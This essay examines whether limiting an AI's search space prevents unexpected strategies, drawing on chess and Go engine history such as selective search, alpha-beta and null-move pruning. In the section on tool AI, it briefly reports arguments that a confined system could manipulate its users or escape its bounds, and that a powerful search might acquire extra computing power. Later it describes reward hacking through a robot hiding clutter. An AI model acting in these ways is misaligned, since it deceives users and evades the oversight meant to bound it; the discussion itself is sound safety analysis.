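# Does restricting an AI's search space prevent unexpected strategies? The evidence from game engines

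## How game engines choose a move, and what can be restricted

A game engine is a program that plays a board game such as chess or Go. Most engines choose a move by searching through possible continuations of the game and comparing where they lead. The search space is the set of all sequences of actions that the program could in principle examine. In any complex game, this space is far too large to examine in full, so every practical engine works under restrictions. Engineers have proposed and tried many kinds since 1950. Some reduce the number of moves a program considers, some limit how far ahead it looks, and others keep its play close to that of humans.

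One question in AI safety is whether a system that can examine only a small part of its options can still find a strategy its designers did not foresee. Board games are a convenient place to test this because the rules are exact, the games are on record, and expert players can say which moves surprised them. "Restricting the search" can mean half a dozen different things, and telling them apart takes some knowledge of how an engine chooses a move.

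### The game tree and minimax

The basic design goes back to *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, in which the mathematician Claude Shannon (1950) described what programmers now call a game tree. The root of the tree is the current position. It has one branch for each legal action, meaning each move that the rules allow, whether or not the program examines it. Each branch ends in a new position, which has its own branches for the opponent's replies. One move by one player is a ply, so a move and the reply to it make two ply. Arthur Samuel introduced the word in a 1959 paper on machine learning, according to *A Review of Game-Tree Pruning* (Marsland, 1986).

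Chess has no dice or hidden cards, so every position is either a forced win for one side or a draw. In principle, a program could play perfectly by following every line in the game tree to its end and working backward. Shannon showed that this is impractical. A typical position offers about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly 1,000 possibilities, and a typical game of about 40 moves per side gives some 10<sup>120</sup> lines of play. A machine that checked one line every microsecond would need more than 10<sup>90</sup> years to choose its first move. Looking up the right move in a table is also impractical, since the table would need around 10<sup>43</sup> entries.

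An engine therefore stops searching early and estimates the value of the position it has reached, using a rule called the evaluation function. Shannon's sample function counts 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn. It takes off half a point for certain kinds of weak pawn, adds a tenth of a point for each available move, and subtracts Black's total from White's. The king gets 200 points, so that losing it outweighs everything else. Shannon called the weights rough estimates, and pointed out that such a score means little in the middle of an exchange. If the search stops just after White's queen has captured Black's, White appears to be a queen ahead, even though Black will recapture on the next move.

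Minimax turns these scores into a choice. In Shannon's illustration, White has three possible moves and Black has three replies to each, so the program scores the nine positions that can arise after two ply. Black will choose the reply with the lowest score, so each White move is worth only the lowest of the three scores that can follow it. Those minimums are +1, −7 and −6, and White plays the first move because its minimum is the highest. With more ply, the program works back from the final positions to the root in the same way, taking the minimum where Black moves and the maximum where White moves. The number of ply is the search depth, and looking three moves ahead for each side already takes about a billion evaluations.

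Alpha-beta pruning reduces this work by leaving moves out of the search, and it doesn't change the chosen move. Suppose the program has found that White's first move in Shannon's tree is worth +1. It turns to the second move, and the first reply it tries scores −7. The program can skip the other two replies, because Black can already hold White to −7 and White has a better move. If the −6 also comes up first under the third move, the program skips two more replies and arrives at the same move after scoring five positions instead of nine. *The Tree Prune (TP) Algorithm* (Hart and Edwards, 1961), an early memo on the method, works through a tree of 40 positions of which the program had to examine 27. The reduction grows with depth and depends on trying good moves early. With 30 moves in every position and a depth of four ply, plain minimax scores 810,000 final positions. Alpha-beta needs to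 score only 1,799 with the best possible ordering, according to a formula that Marsland gives. But alpha-beta still returns the move that minimax would have returned at the same depth and with the same evaluation function, even if that move is a blunder.

This is safe pruning because the moves left out provably cannot affect the choice. Programmers have also used rules of thumb to drop moves that look weak, and Shannon's own paper proposed a selective strategy of this sort. Plaat (2026) calls this forward pruning in *Learning to Play*, a textbook on game-playing programs, and notes that the rule may be wrong, causing the program to miss a good move that only a search would have revealed.

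Alpha-beta search is old but still used. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) describes Stockfish 17, then the strongest chess engine, as built on alpha-beta search, with a neural network to help with evaluation.

### Sampling, networks and self-play

This approach worked poorly for Go. According to Plaat, a typical Go position has around 200 possible moves, compared with 35 in chess, and programmers never found a fast and reliable evaluation function for the game. In 2006 the computer scientist Rémi Coulom introduced a different method, Monte Carlo tree search, which builds its tree from samples.

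The program simulates many games from the current position. In each one, it first moves down through the stored part of the tree, favouring moves that did well in earlier simulations but also trying moves it has seldom played. When it reaches the edge of the stored tree, it adds a new position. In the original form of the method, it then plays random moves until the game ends. Finally, it updates the record of wins and visits at every stored position it passed through. After a few thousand simulations, the tree is deep where the results were good and shallow elsewhere, and the program plays the move it visited most often.

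A system's search budget is the total number of positions, simulations or candidates it may examine before acting. *Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2021), a review of the method, notes that designers set the budget either as a number of simulations or as an amount of time. The estimates of a widely used version of the algorithm are proven to converge eventually to the minimax value, but the proof doesn't guarantee that they will do so within a given budget. At any practical budget, some branches get very few visits. Because the method averages results, one strong reply by the opponent can go unnoticed among many weak ones until the search has returned to it often enough.

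Engines came to use neural networks for most of the guesswork. A policy network gives each legal move a probability, and a value network estimates who will win from a given position. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, combined both with Monte Carlo tree search. The policy network steered the simulations toward probable moves, using a formula that weighs its probabilities against the results so far, and the value network helped to judge the positions they reached. A policy network can also play without search if the program takes the most probable move. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) studies a network from the open-source engine Leela Chess Zero that reaches grandmaster level this way.

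AlphaGo's policy network first learned from the moves of human experts. Its successors learned from self-play instead, meaning games against copies of themselves. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes this process in AlphaZero, a program for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. The network begins with random settings. The program plays both sides of a game and chooses each move by tree search. Training then adjusts the network to bring its move probabilities closer to those the search arrived at and its value estimates closer to the actual result of the game. The adjusted network guides a better search, which produces better games for further training. For chess, AlphaZero trained on 44 million games.

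Search still makes such a network play much better. AlphaGo Zero, the Go program on which DeepMind based AlphaZero, reached a rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it, when it played the network's most probable move. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues explain in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that a 200-point gap on this scale means the stronger player wins three games in four.

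### What a designer can restrict

The machinery offers six places to intervene.

- **Legal actions.** AlphaZero's network has outputs for 4,672 conceivable chess moves, and the program sets the probability of every illegal one to zero. The same device could remove a move that the rules allow but the designer does not want.
- **Moves examined.** The move generator of GNU Go, a program from before the Monte Carlo era, lists only what Plaat calls "sensible" moves, such as those that connect stones or make territory.
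- **Search depth.** NeuroChess, an early program with a neural evaluation function, won 13 percent of its games against GnuChess in a test with the search fixed at depth 2.
- **Search budget.** AlphaZero ran 800 simulations for each move during its training.
- **Distance from a reference policy.** A reference policy is a trusted pattern of behaviour, often imitated from humans, that a system stays close to. The version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015 is a loose example: it narrowed its search with a policy network that had begun by imitating expert play, though later training moved the network away from pure imitation.
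- **Whether there is any search.** Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, built a chess player that scores each legal move with a network and looks at no continuations. It reached a blitz rating of 2895 against humans on the website Lichess. Its training data did come from a searching engine, Stockfish 16.

Restrictions can also be hard or soft. A hard restriction makes an option impossible to choose, while a soft one only makes the system less likely to examine or choose it. AlphaZero's exclusion of illegal moves is hard, because further simulation cannot restore an excluded move. A low probability from the policy network is a soft restriction. The search visits the move only a few times at first, but visits it more if the early results are good.

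Whether a restriction is soft or hard can depend on the search budget. *Monte Carlo ∗-Minimax Search* (2013) describes a technique in which the search may at first consider only the first few moves on its list, with the limit slowly relaxing as simulations accumulate. Given enough time, the search examines every move, so the restriction is soft. If time runs out before the search reaches the moves at the bottom of the list, the restriction is in effect hard for that decision. A designer who calls a restriction soft or hard should therefore specify the budget.

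Restricting which moves an engine may play is different from restricting which positions it examines. Removing a move from the list of legal actions does the first, while limiting search depth does only the second. A chess program that examines all moves to a depth of two ply can still play any legal move. It could even begin a long combination that it hasn't calculated, choosing the first move for some other reason, such as a small gain in mobility two ply later. The player that Ruoss and colleagues built is the extreme case, since it examines no future positions but can play any legal move. A shallow search can also produce startling play within its range. Shannon expected a machine of this type to play "brilliantly" up to its limits, and to give up its queen readily whenever the reward fell within them.

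Forward pruning restricts which moves a program examines, and at the current position it also restricts which moves the program can play. If GNU Go's generator leaves a move off the list for that position, the program cannot play it. One ply deeper, the moves left off the list are the opponent's. The program then chooses its move without considering those replies, although the opponent can still play them.

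## What counts as an unexpected strategy, and why restriction might prevent it

A restriction that prevents one kind of surprise can cause another. A chess program that searches only two ply ahead won't calculate a deep combination, but it may well allow its opponent one that a club player would have avoided. Whether a restriction works therefore depends on which surprises the designer wants to prevent.

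An unexpected strategy is a way of playing that the designers or experts in the game did not foresee. It may be a discovery, a blunder or an exploit. A discovery is a strong move or plan that no expert had considered. For example, the poker program Libratus beat champion players in 2017 with aggressive "overbets" that top players did not use at the time. A blunder is a bad move that no expert expected, perhaps because no competent human would make it. An exploit wins through a weakness in the opponent, the rules or the scoring, and stops winning once someone fixes that weakness.

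The Libratus case comes from *AI Finds A Way*, in which Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected 26 accounts of surprising behaviour in AI systems, most of them written for the collection by the researchers involved. The collection separates cases in which a system found something new from those in which it gamed its training signal or broke a constraint its developers had intended. Dharna, Lu and colleagues think the same optimisation process produces all of these, because it rewards whatever scores well, whether or not a human has ever tried it. They chose the cases for being surprising, so the collection can't show how often such behaviour occurs.

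A discovery can be hard to tell from a blunder when it happens. When AlphaGo played move 37 against Lee Sedol, some Go players thought the operator had made a mistake. Chess had a similar case almost forty years earlier.

### Duchess against Kaissa

In August 1977, the Soviet program Kaissa, the reigning computer world champion, played Duke University's Duchess in the first round of the second World Computer Chess Championship in Toronto. On move 34, Duchess's queen gave check from a8. Kaissa could have moved its king out of check, but it blocked with a rook on e8 (34...Re8), and Duchess captured the rook without losing anything in return.

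As chess writers usually tell the story, the masters in the hall, including former world champion Mikhail Botvinnik, took the move for a bug. The programmers then ran a trace overnight to see what Kaissa's search had found after the king move, 34...Kg7. The line begins with a queen sacrifice, 35.Qf8+, which the king has to accept. White's bishop then gives check on h6, White's rook gives check on c8, and mate follows on move 39. Kaissa's rook sacrifice prevents this by moving the rook off e7, where it blocked the black queen's path to f8. The black queen can then capture the white queen on f8.

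By the definitions above, Kaissa's 34...Re8 was a modest discovery that looked like a blunder. It was the best move in a losing position, and Kaissa still lost after 48 moves.

Contemporary reports blame a bug for Kaissa's defeat, but not for the rook sacrifice. Peter Jennings, who covered the tournament for the magazine Byte (1978), gives the mating line and describes the sacrifice as necessary. He attributes an earlier queen move, 26...Qf5, to an apparent bug introduced by the programmers the evening before the tournament. The move looked unimportant, but within four moves the queen was dangerously short of squares. Sports Illustrated's *Let's go, big beige machine!* (1977) also blames a bug for the loss, but dates the reprogramming to a few weeks before the event and doesn't name a move. Neither report casts doubt on the rook sacrifice. Jennings mentions that Botvinnik attended, but doesn't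 record that he or anyone else mistook the sacrifice for a malfunction, so that part of the story rests on later retellings.

Kaissa's selective analysis probably also contributed to its blunder on move 32. According to Jennings, Kaissa had decided that the queen's trip to a8 was not an important threat, so it had not fully analysed what would follow. Two moves later the queen was on a8. The discovery in the same game, by contrast, came from examining a line. The game contains no exploit, because although Duchess profited from Kaissa's mistakes, its attack would have been good play against any opponent in that position.

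### The argument for restriction

The argument that restricting a system prevents unexpected strategies has four premises:

1. A system cannot follow a strategy that it cannot select.
2. If the remaining space is small enough, designers can foresee what is in it.
3. The restriction applies to everything that produces the system's behaviour.
4. The restriction stays in force.

The conclusion follows if all four claims hold, but a designer can be right about some and wrong about others.

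Almost by definition, a program cannot select a move that its search excludes, but this premise applies to fewer restrictions than it seems to. A limit on search depth, for example, leaves every legal move open to selection. A strategy is also usually more than a single move, so a program that cannot play one move may reach the same end through others. Strategies have sometimes reappeared in this way after a ban.

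The tournament in Toronto also shows how a restriction can miss part of a system. All but two of the sixteen programs used an opening book, a stored table of positions with the moves that human masters consider best. Kaissa's book held 10,000 positions. A program doesn't search while it follows its book, so limiting its search to two ply would not have changed those moves, which would still have reflected long analysis by human players.

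A restriction can also lapse without anyone deciding to lift it. In the second round, Dark Horse opened with a knight move that was not in the opening book of its opponent, CHAOS. CHAOS discarded the book and began to search. By the third move the game had reached a standard position, the Four Knights, but CHAOS could no longer recognise it. If the book had been meant to keep CHAOS's play conventional, Dark Horse's first move would have removed that restriction.

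Another programmer at the event had covered up a bug nearly ten years old with a routine that restarted the program and skipped the faulty analysis. By Jennings's count, the routine ran three times in the first round, ten in the second and 20 in the third. In the fourth, something about the position set off a loop and it ran 800,000 times. The program avoided crashing but did not win. The routine had worked in every earlier tournament but failed in a position that nobody had tested.

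### Tool AI and bounded services

The best-known defence of restriction in AI safety comes from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. In 2012 he criticised the Singularity Institute, an organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI, for neglecting the difference between a tool and an agent. LessWrong's *Tool AI* describes the standard example of a tool, Google Maps, which uses complex algorithms and large amounts of data to plan a route, then shows it to the user and leaves the driving to them.

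*Tools versus agents*, a commentary on the critique, quotes Karnofsky's definitions of a tool and an agent. Both start by calculating which action would maximise some parameter, based on the data they have. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool reports it to the user, along with the intermediate outcomes it would probably cause and other actions that would also score well. In the commentary's example, a system asked to prevent human suffering might find two plans, killing everyone or curing all diseases. With a tool, a person sees both plans before anything happens and can reject the first.

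This restricts what the system can do without restricting its search. Kaissa illustrates the appeal of this approach. Its move looked like a malfunction, but a five-move line explained it, and any strong player could check that line. If the program had displayed the line before moving, the move would have puzzled nobody.

This protection depends on the user being able to judge a plan from the summary, though. Someone who always plays the move a chess engine displays will also play its unexpected strategies. If they veto every move they don't understand, they will reject good discoveries as well as blunders. A cautious operator in Toronto might well have vetoed 34...Re8, moved the king and been mated five moves later.

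Eric Drexler, known for early work on nanotechnology, applies the restriction to the task. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) questions the habit of picturing advanced AI as a single agent pursuing a goal, and proposes thinking of it as a collection of services. LessWrong's *AI Services CAIS* defines a service as a system that delivers bounded results for a task, using bounded resources in bounded time, whereas an agent pursues open-ended goals for an unlimited period. Drexler does not think this means settling for weak AI. A later update on large language models, *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, still treats general intelligence as a property of flexible systems of services, and the services can include AI research itself.

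A chess engine fits the definition of a service well. It returns one move at a time within a time limit, which in Toronto was two hours for the first 40 moves. Drexler's bounds are meant to keep a system from pursuing goals beyond its task, not to let experts foresee how it will perform the task, so surprising chess moves don't refute him. Kaissa could surprise its audience with a move, but it could do nothing except play chess. How reassuring that is depends on the task. A surprise in chess can at worst lose the game, while a service that ran a power grid could do serious harm without leaving its task.

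More recent advocates of narrow AI accept that nobody can reliably determine which actions a trained system will take to reach its objective. They treat this as a reason to limit what the system is for and how far it can act by itself. Their argument holds only if the system cannot select the dangerous actions and the restriction lasts.

Critics have concentrated on whether such a restriction would last. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Singularity Institute, replied to Karnofsky that a tool AI would not be trivial to build, and that it was not obvious that general AI should or would take this form. *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* summarises this reply along with one from the essayist Gwern Branwen, who argued that systems limited to computing advice for humans would be less intelligent and less efficient than agents. If so, people using a tool have a continuing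 reason to let it act. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Branwen also lists ways in which a confined question-answering system could go wrong. Its answers might manipulate users into asking easy questions, or its definition of "staying inside the box" might change as it learned more about the world. The possibility of manipulation raises doubt about the premise that the restriction covers everything, because if people carry out the system's advice, its behaviour includes what it can get them to do.

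In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that the danger comes from the search itself. A powerful enough search for plans may return one that meets the stated criterion in a way nobody intended. If the search also manages its own resources, it may take harmful steps along the way, such as acquiring more computing power. On this view, tools and agents share this danger, and only a restriction on the search itself would help.

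### How small is small enough

A restriction can remove almost all of a search space and still leave far too much to inspect, which is one problem with the remaining premise, that designers can foresee what is in a small space. Suppose a designer leaves a program only two moves to choose from in every position. Over a game of 40 moves, the program's choices can still form 2<sup>40</sup> different sequences, or about 1.1 trillion, even if the opponent's replies are fixed in advance. Checking one sequence every second would take about 35,000 years. If the opponent also has two options each time, the number rises to 2<sup>80</sup>, or about 10<sup>24</sup>, which is still a tiny fraction of the 10<sup>120</sup> lines in Shannon's estimate for chess.

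With *b* options at each of *n* moves, there are *b*<sup>*n*</sup> sequences, so the length of the task matters as much as the number of options. Two options give 1,024 sequences over 10 moves, which a patient person could go through in a day or two, and about a million over 20 moves.

Even when a game has too many possible move sequences to list, a designer can predict some things about all of them from the rules. In chess, a bishop moves only diagonally, so one that starts on a light square will never stand on a dark one. Designers have to rely on properties like this to predict what can happen in a large search space, but the properties that matter most for safety are seldom so simple.

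Having few legal moves does not guarantee foresight either. Chessprogramming wiki's *WCCC 1977* includes the score of the Toronto game, which is enough to reconstruct the position in which Kaissa gave up its rook. Kaissa had exactly four legal replies to the check. Two of them put the queen in the way and lost it for nothing, which left the king move and the rook move. If the usual story is right, a former world champion misjudged the choice between those two. The difficulty was in seeing what each move led to, which took a further nine ply to become clear.

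### Predicting a win without predicting the moves

Yudkowsky's 2008 essay "Expected Creative Surprises" points out that people can often predict the result of a game without predicting how it will go. *Seq Rerun Expected Creative Surprises*, a later post reintroducing the essay, summarises this as a balance between unpredictable actions and predictable outcomes. This differs from the unpredictability of noise. A beginner watching one game played by a strong engine and another by a program that picks legal moves at random can't name the next move of either, but can be confident that the engine will beat an ordinary player and that the random program will lose.

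We can predict that an engine will win without predicting its moves, because many different games end in a win. If an engine has two winning moves at each of its 40 turns and chooses between them by tossing a coin, it is certain to win, but any particular sequence of its choices has a probability of about one in 1.1 trillion.

Chess ratings work on the same principle. In the standard Elo formula, a player rated *d* points above the opponent has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10<sup>−*d*/400</sup>), counting a draw as half a win. A lead of 800 points gives 0.99. The formula uses only past results and no information about the moves, so it can mislead if an opponent finds a weakness that no earlier opponent had exploited.

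Yampolskiy (2019) argues in *Unpredictability of AI* that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the specific actions of a system more intelligent than they are, even if they know its goals. Anyone who could would be able to take the same actions themselves, and so would be just as capable. The argument is sound for chess, but it rules out only perfect prediction. A good player guesses many of an engine's moves correctly, and the designer of a deterministic engine can find out any move in advance by running a second copy, although this may not reveal the reason for it.

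Restricting an engine until it is weaker than its designers doesn't make it much more predictable in practice. A grandmaster will beat a beginner almost every time but still can't say which mistakes the beginner will make. Weakening the engine removes some discoveries but adds blunders, and its designers can no longer be confident that it will win.

A prediction about an outcome covers only what the outcome measures. This hardly matters in chess, where the result is all that anyone asked for. Elsewhere, a high score can come from reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure without doing what the measure was meant to capture. Dharna and colleagues give the example of a household robot trained to minimise visible clutter. Its owner can predict with some confidence that the floor will be clear, but may not foresee that the robot will clear it by hiding things under the table.

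## Discarding moves before looking at them: selective search in chess

Early chess programs dropped most moves without examining them because the computers of the time were too slow to search many. Shannon's 1950 paper described two types of program. Type A examines every legal move for both sides down to a fixed depth. Type B examines only the moves that pass a preliminary test, and follows some lines further than others.

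Shannon expected type A to play slowly and badly. Even at one position per microsecond, a very optimistic speed in 1950, a search three moves deep for each side would take more than 16 minutes. It would also stop at that depth regardless of the position, even with a king in check. Human masters consider far fewer positions. Shannon cited an experiment by the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot, who asked masters to choose a move while thinking aloud. In one case, the master considered only 44 positions along 16 lines, the longest four and a half moves deep.

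Type B imitates this with two functions. The first, *g*(*P*), tests whether position *P* is calm enough to score. It equals 1 if, for example, a piece is under attack from a less valuable one, and the program follows the line until *g*(*P*) = 0. Shannon suggested following each line for at least two moves and at most about ten. The second function, *h*(*P*, *M*), rates whether move *M* is worth exploring in position *P*. Checks, captures and attacking moves rate high, defensive moves medium, and most other moves low. The required rating rises with depth, so the program examines all of its own first moves but only the more forceful replies, and progressively fewer moves after that.

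In this version the engine can still play any legal move, since the selection starts with the opponent's replies. Shannon also warned that the test should not remove moves that merely look bad, such as one that leaves a piece where the opponent can capture it. These moves are often very strong because the capture is a mistake. They are also the most likely to surprise a human expert, and a quick test has trouble telling them from blunders.

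### Plausible-move generators

Later programmers discarded more moves by using a plausible-move generator, which gives each legal move a quick score based on rules of thumb and passes only the few highest-scoring moves to the search. It does this for both sides, in every position the search reaches.

Alex Bernstein's program of the late 1950s kept only seven moves in each position. According to the Chess Programming Wiki, it ran on an IBM 704, searched four ply deep in about eight minutes, and scored positions on material, mobility, control of squares and the king's defence. If each position has 30 legal moves, a full search to that depth covers 30<sup>4</sup> = 810,000 lines, while a seven-move search covers 7<sup>4</sup> = 2,401. At the same speed per line, the full search would have taken about 45 hours for each move.

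Other programs considered fewer moves the deeper they searched. Chess Programming Wiki's *Type B Strategy* lists how many moves several of them kept. One was a program that Alan Kotok and other students wrote at MIT around 1960, based on the work of AI pioneer John McCarthy.

| Program | Moves kept at each of the first four ply | Lines after four ply | Share of 810,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bernstein | 7, 7, 7, 7 | 2,401 | 0.3% |
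| Kotok and McCarthy | 4, 3, 2, 2 | 48 | 0.006% |
| Mac Hack | 15, 15, 9, 9 | 18,225 | 2.3% |

Richard Greenblatt, an MIT programmer and a good chess player, thought he could improve on Kotok's program. His Mac Hack contained about fifty rules of thumb drawn from his own chess knowledge, according to the Computer History Museum's *Getting Going*. It kept seven moves at the fifth ply, and *MacHack Attack* gives the total as 127,575 lines. A full five-ply search would have 24.3 million. Mac Hack entered the Massachusetts Amateur Championship in January 1967. Marsland's *Computer Chess and Search* (1991) rates it above every earlier program and most casual players.

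These counts leave out the savings from alpha-beta pruning. With ideal move ordering, alpha-beta can search the full four-ply tree by scoring 1,799 final positions, fewer than the 2,401 in Bernstein's reduced tree. This safe form of pruning could therefore have replaced much of the risky kind. But a programmer could also combine the two, which would cut the count to 97 with seven moves in each position and ideal ordering. Discarding moves therefore remained attractive even after alpha-beta became well known.

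The argument for restriction assumes that designers can foresee what a small space contains, and Bernstein's limit comes close to meeting that condition. At one line per second, reading 2,401 lines would take 40 minutes, while reading 810,000 would take more than nine days. Shannon had noted that a designer could in principle calculate any move the machine would choose, but that this would be impractically slow. Bernstein did not foresee everything his program would do. *The History of Computer Chess Part 4 Alex Bernstein Continued* (2019) quotes him as saying that it played a respectable beginner's game, and that "every once in a while it made a move which was remarkably good". He probably meant good for a beginner, so this is evidence that a limit of seven moves left room for pleasant surprises, but not that the program found anything new to experts.

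### How a discarded reply changes the choice

A small example shows how pruning can cause a surprise. White has two moves, A and B, and Black has two replies to each. The scores are from White's point of view.

| White's move | Scores after Black's replies | Value with all replies | Value without the −5 reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +2, −5 | −5 | +2 |
| B | +1, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Engine plays** | | **B** | **A** |

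Under full minimax, A is worth −5 and B is worth 0, so the engine plays B. Now suppose the generator discards the −5 reply because its first move, a sacrifice, appears to lose a rook. A now seems to be worth +2, so the engine plays it. A designer who had searched the whole tree would have expected B. If Black finds the sacrifice, White ends up seven points worse off than the engine calculated. Alpha-beta never makes this mistake, because it skips only replies that cannot change the choice.

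Discarding one of the engine's own moves has the opposite effect. Suppose White also has a move C, with replies worth +4 and +3. Full minimax would now play C, but if the generator leaves C off the list, the engine can't play it. Supporters of restriction have this kind of case in mind, where the restriction removes a strong, unusual move from the search.

Both effects occur because the engine picks the highest-scoring of its own moves and assumes the opponent will pick the one that scores lowest for the engine. Removing moves from a list can't raise its highest score or reduce its lowest. Dropping the engine's own moves can therefore only make its position look worse than it is, while dropping the opponent's can only make it look better. The first error makes the engine miss opportunities, and the second leads it into traps. A generator that drops moves for both sides makes both errors,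 and in a deep tree they can add up or cancel out.

Even a good move generator will often discard the best move at least once in a game. If it keeps the best move 95 percent of the time and its mistakes are independent, the chance that it keeps the best move on all 40 of the engine's turns is 0.95<sup>40</sup>, or about 13 percent. This calculation includes only the current position at each turn, not the thousands of positions further down the search tree.

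### Why the Northwestern program changed

The best-known selective program of the early 1970s was called Chess. Larry Atkin and Keith Gorlen started it in 1968 as students at Northwestern University, and David Slate, a physics graduate student, joined them the following year. Its early versions won the first three North American computer championships, which the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) ran from 1970. According to Wall (2020), in *CHESS x.x Chess Program*, the program won all nine of its games in those events.

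Slate and Atkin nevertheless thought the program was weak. In a 1977 chapter quoted in Chess Programming Wiki's *Chess (Program)*, they put Chess 3.6, the last selective version, at the lower end of class C, roughly the level of a modest club player in the United States. They expected its luck to run out soon in "ridiculous, humiliating blunders". Its code had also become so disorganised that they had trouble finding even the evaluation function in the printed listing.

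Chess 3.6 had trouble partly because it used the same simple evaluation function to score the positions where the search stopped and to choose which moves to keep earlier in the tree. If the function misjudged a sacrifice, the program dropped the move and never reached the later positions that would have shown the mistake. Marsland quotes Slate and Atkin's view that the main design problem in selective search is the risk of excluding a key move near the root of the tree.

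Slate and Atkin rewrote their chess program in 1973. The old version used a generator to select plausible moves, much as other programs did. They had grown deeply dissatisfied with it over the years, and a suggestion from Peter Frey, who later edited a book on computer chess, prompted them to drop it. The new program, Chess 4.0, examined every legal move. To make this fast enough, the 4.x versions searched to one ply, then two, then three, using the results of each search to put good moves first in the next. They also stored the results for positions they had already examined, so they could reuse them when a different order of moves led to the same position. Both methods save time without requiring a guess about which moves are plausible.

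Chess 4.0 won the 1973 North American championship with three wins and a draw, a few months after the rewrite and with little testing. At the first world championship, in 1974, it lost to CHAOS, which still used selective search, and finished second behind Kaissa. Later versions won the North American title in 1975, 1976, 1977 and 1979, and the world title in Toronto in 1977. In 1978, Chess 4.6 won all five of its games in an open tournament in Minnesota.

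These results do not isolate the effect of full-width search. The program was already winning before the change, and the rewrite also brought new methods and cleaner code. Its hardware changed too, from a CDC 6400 to the much faster Cyber 176. The titles show that a program could give up selective search and stay ahead of its rivals. The evidence that it also became a much better player is Slate and Atkin's low opinion of the old version and the later results against humans.

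Marsland reports that Blitz, another selective program, discarded some moves in every position, but that the time saved was often not worth the risk. Its programmers switched to full-width search once they had a Cray supercomputer, and the program, renamed Cray Blitz, won the 1983 world championship. At the 1980 championship, the selective program CHAOS tied for first place with Belle, a full-width program running on special chess hardware. Belle won the playoff convincingly, and Marsland calls this perhaps the best evidence up to then that a deeper search can more than make up for a lack of chess knowledge. But this was one playoff between programs on very different machines, and CHAOS had reached it using selective search. Awit, a selective program from the University of Alberta, tied for second place behind Cray Blitz in 1983.

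Full-width search required far more computation than selective search. In a working paper printed with ACM's *Fourth United States Computer Chess Championship* (1973), the programmer Richard Cichelli reported that Chess 3.6 and Greenblatt's program scored fewer than 20,000 final positions in a search. TECH, a full-width program that judged positions only by counting material, scored as many as 500,000. It spent less than 5 percent of its time applying knowledge of chess.

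### What the selective programs missed

Selective search did suppress some unexpected strategies. Marsland and Björnsson (1997), in *From MiniMax to Manhattan*, write that early programs often neglected good moves and therefore played poorly. They add that programs examining every alternative often find unexpected tactics and defensive resources that humans overlook. Kaissa's rook sacrifice in Toronto was one such resource.

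In the forum thread *Forty five years ago*, a programmer posting as sje recalls a similar pattern in older programs. Selective programs did fairly well when a position called for something obvious, and usually found the right move quickly. Their big problem was positions that needed a move that was not obvious. A move generator built from conventional chess wisdom tends to produce conventional chess, so a designer who wanted fewer discoveries could have used one to limit them.

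It is harder to say how much novelty the restriction removed, because the evidence is programmers' judgements, and none of them counted surprising moves in the same program with and without its generator. The early programs also searched only a few ply, so they would have missed most deep ideas even if they had considered every move. But the examples above show why this kind of restriction should reduce discoveries, and the programmers agree that it did.

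Selective search would still have disappointed a designer who wanted predictable play, because the generator left out the same kinds of moves for the opponent. The program therefore could not anticipate a non-obvious attack against it. The humiliating blunders that Slate and Atkin feared were a form of unexpected behaviour. Nobody at Northwestern could have predicted which position would produce one, since that depended on a move their own rules had judged not worth examining.

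### Passing a turn to save time

Full-width programs soon became selective again, but deeper in the tree. By 1986, according to Marsland, chess programs generally examined every move in the first few layers and searched selectively below that. Such a program no longer rules out any move it could play without considering it, but it can still misjudge a move if it drops the key reply several layers down. Marsland thought most methods for dropping moves were unreliable and advised against them, but he expected programmers to develop sounder ones.

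Marsland and Björnsson report that the most common method in 1997 was the null-move heuristic. A null move is a pass, which the rules of chess don't allow. Having a turn is nearly always an advantage, so the heuristic assumes that a player who is doing well after passing would do at least as well after making a real move.

Suppose White has already found a move worth +1, and the program is now considering a different White move. Before examining Black's replies, it lets Black pass and searches from there to a reduced depth, typically two ply less than usual. If White can't get more than +1 even with two moves in a row, Black almost certainly has a real reply that holds White to +1 or less, so the program drops the new move as no improvement on the first. With 30 moves in each position and ideal move ordering, a search two ply shallower scores only about a thirtieth as many positions, so the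 test adds little computation even when it fails and the program has to do the full search.

The heuristic fails in zugzwang, a position in which every legal move harms the player making it. In one example, White has a king on f5 and a pawn on e4, Black has a king on d4 and a pawn on e5, and there are no other pieces. The pawns block each other, and each king guards its own pawn while attacking the other. Whoever has to move must step away with the king, losing the pawn and then the game.

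If it is Black's turn, Black loses. But the null-move test lets Black pass, so White has to move and loses the pawn. The program has followed its rules correctly, but it wrongly rates the position as very good for Black. A program playing White might therefore avoid this winning position, and one playing Black might enter it.

Programmers guard against this weakness. Most programs in 1997 turned the heuristic off in the endgame, where zugzwang is more common. They also didn't let a player pass while in check, or allow two passes in a row. In 2002, Omid David-Tabibi and Nathan Netanyahu proposed a version in which a successful test reduces the depth of the remaining search instead of ending it. This loosens the restriction, because the shallower search may still correct the mistake.

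### Looking less deeply at unlikely moves

Late-move reductions work on the same principle. The program sorts the moves in a position from most to least promising and searches the first few to full depth. It searches the rest less deeply, and searches one of them again at full depth only if the shallower search gives it a better score than expected.

For example, a program might search the first four of 30 moves to 12 ply and the other 26 to nine. If the twentieth move is a queen sacrifice that wins back the queen and more at the eleventh ply, the nine-ply search finds only the loss of the queen, and the program goes on to the next move. If it has time for another round, with a normal depth of 14 ply and a reduced depth of 11, the reduced search will find the gain, and the program will then search the sacrifice to the full 14 ply. Bernstein's generator would have discarded the same move however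 long the computer ran.

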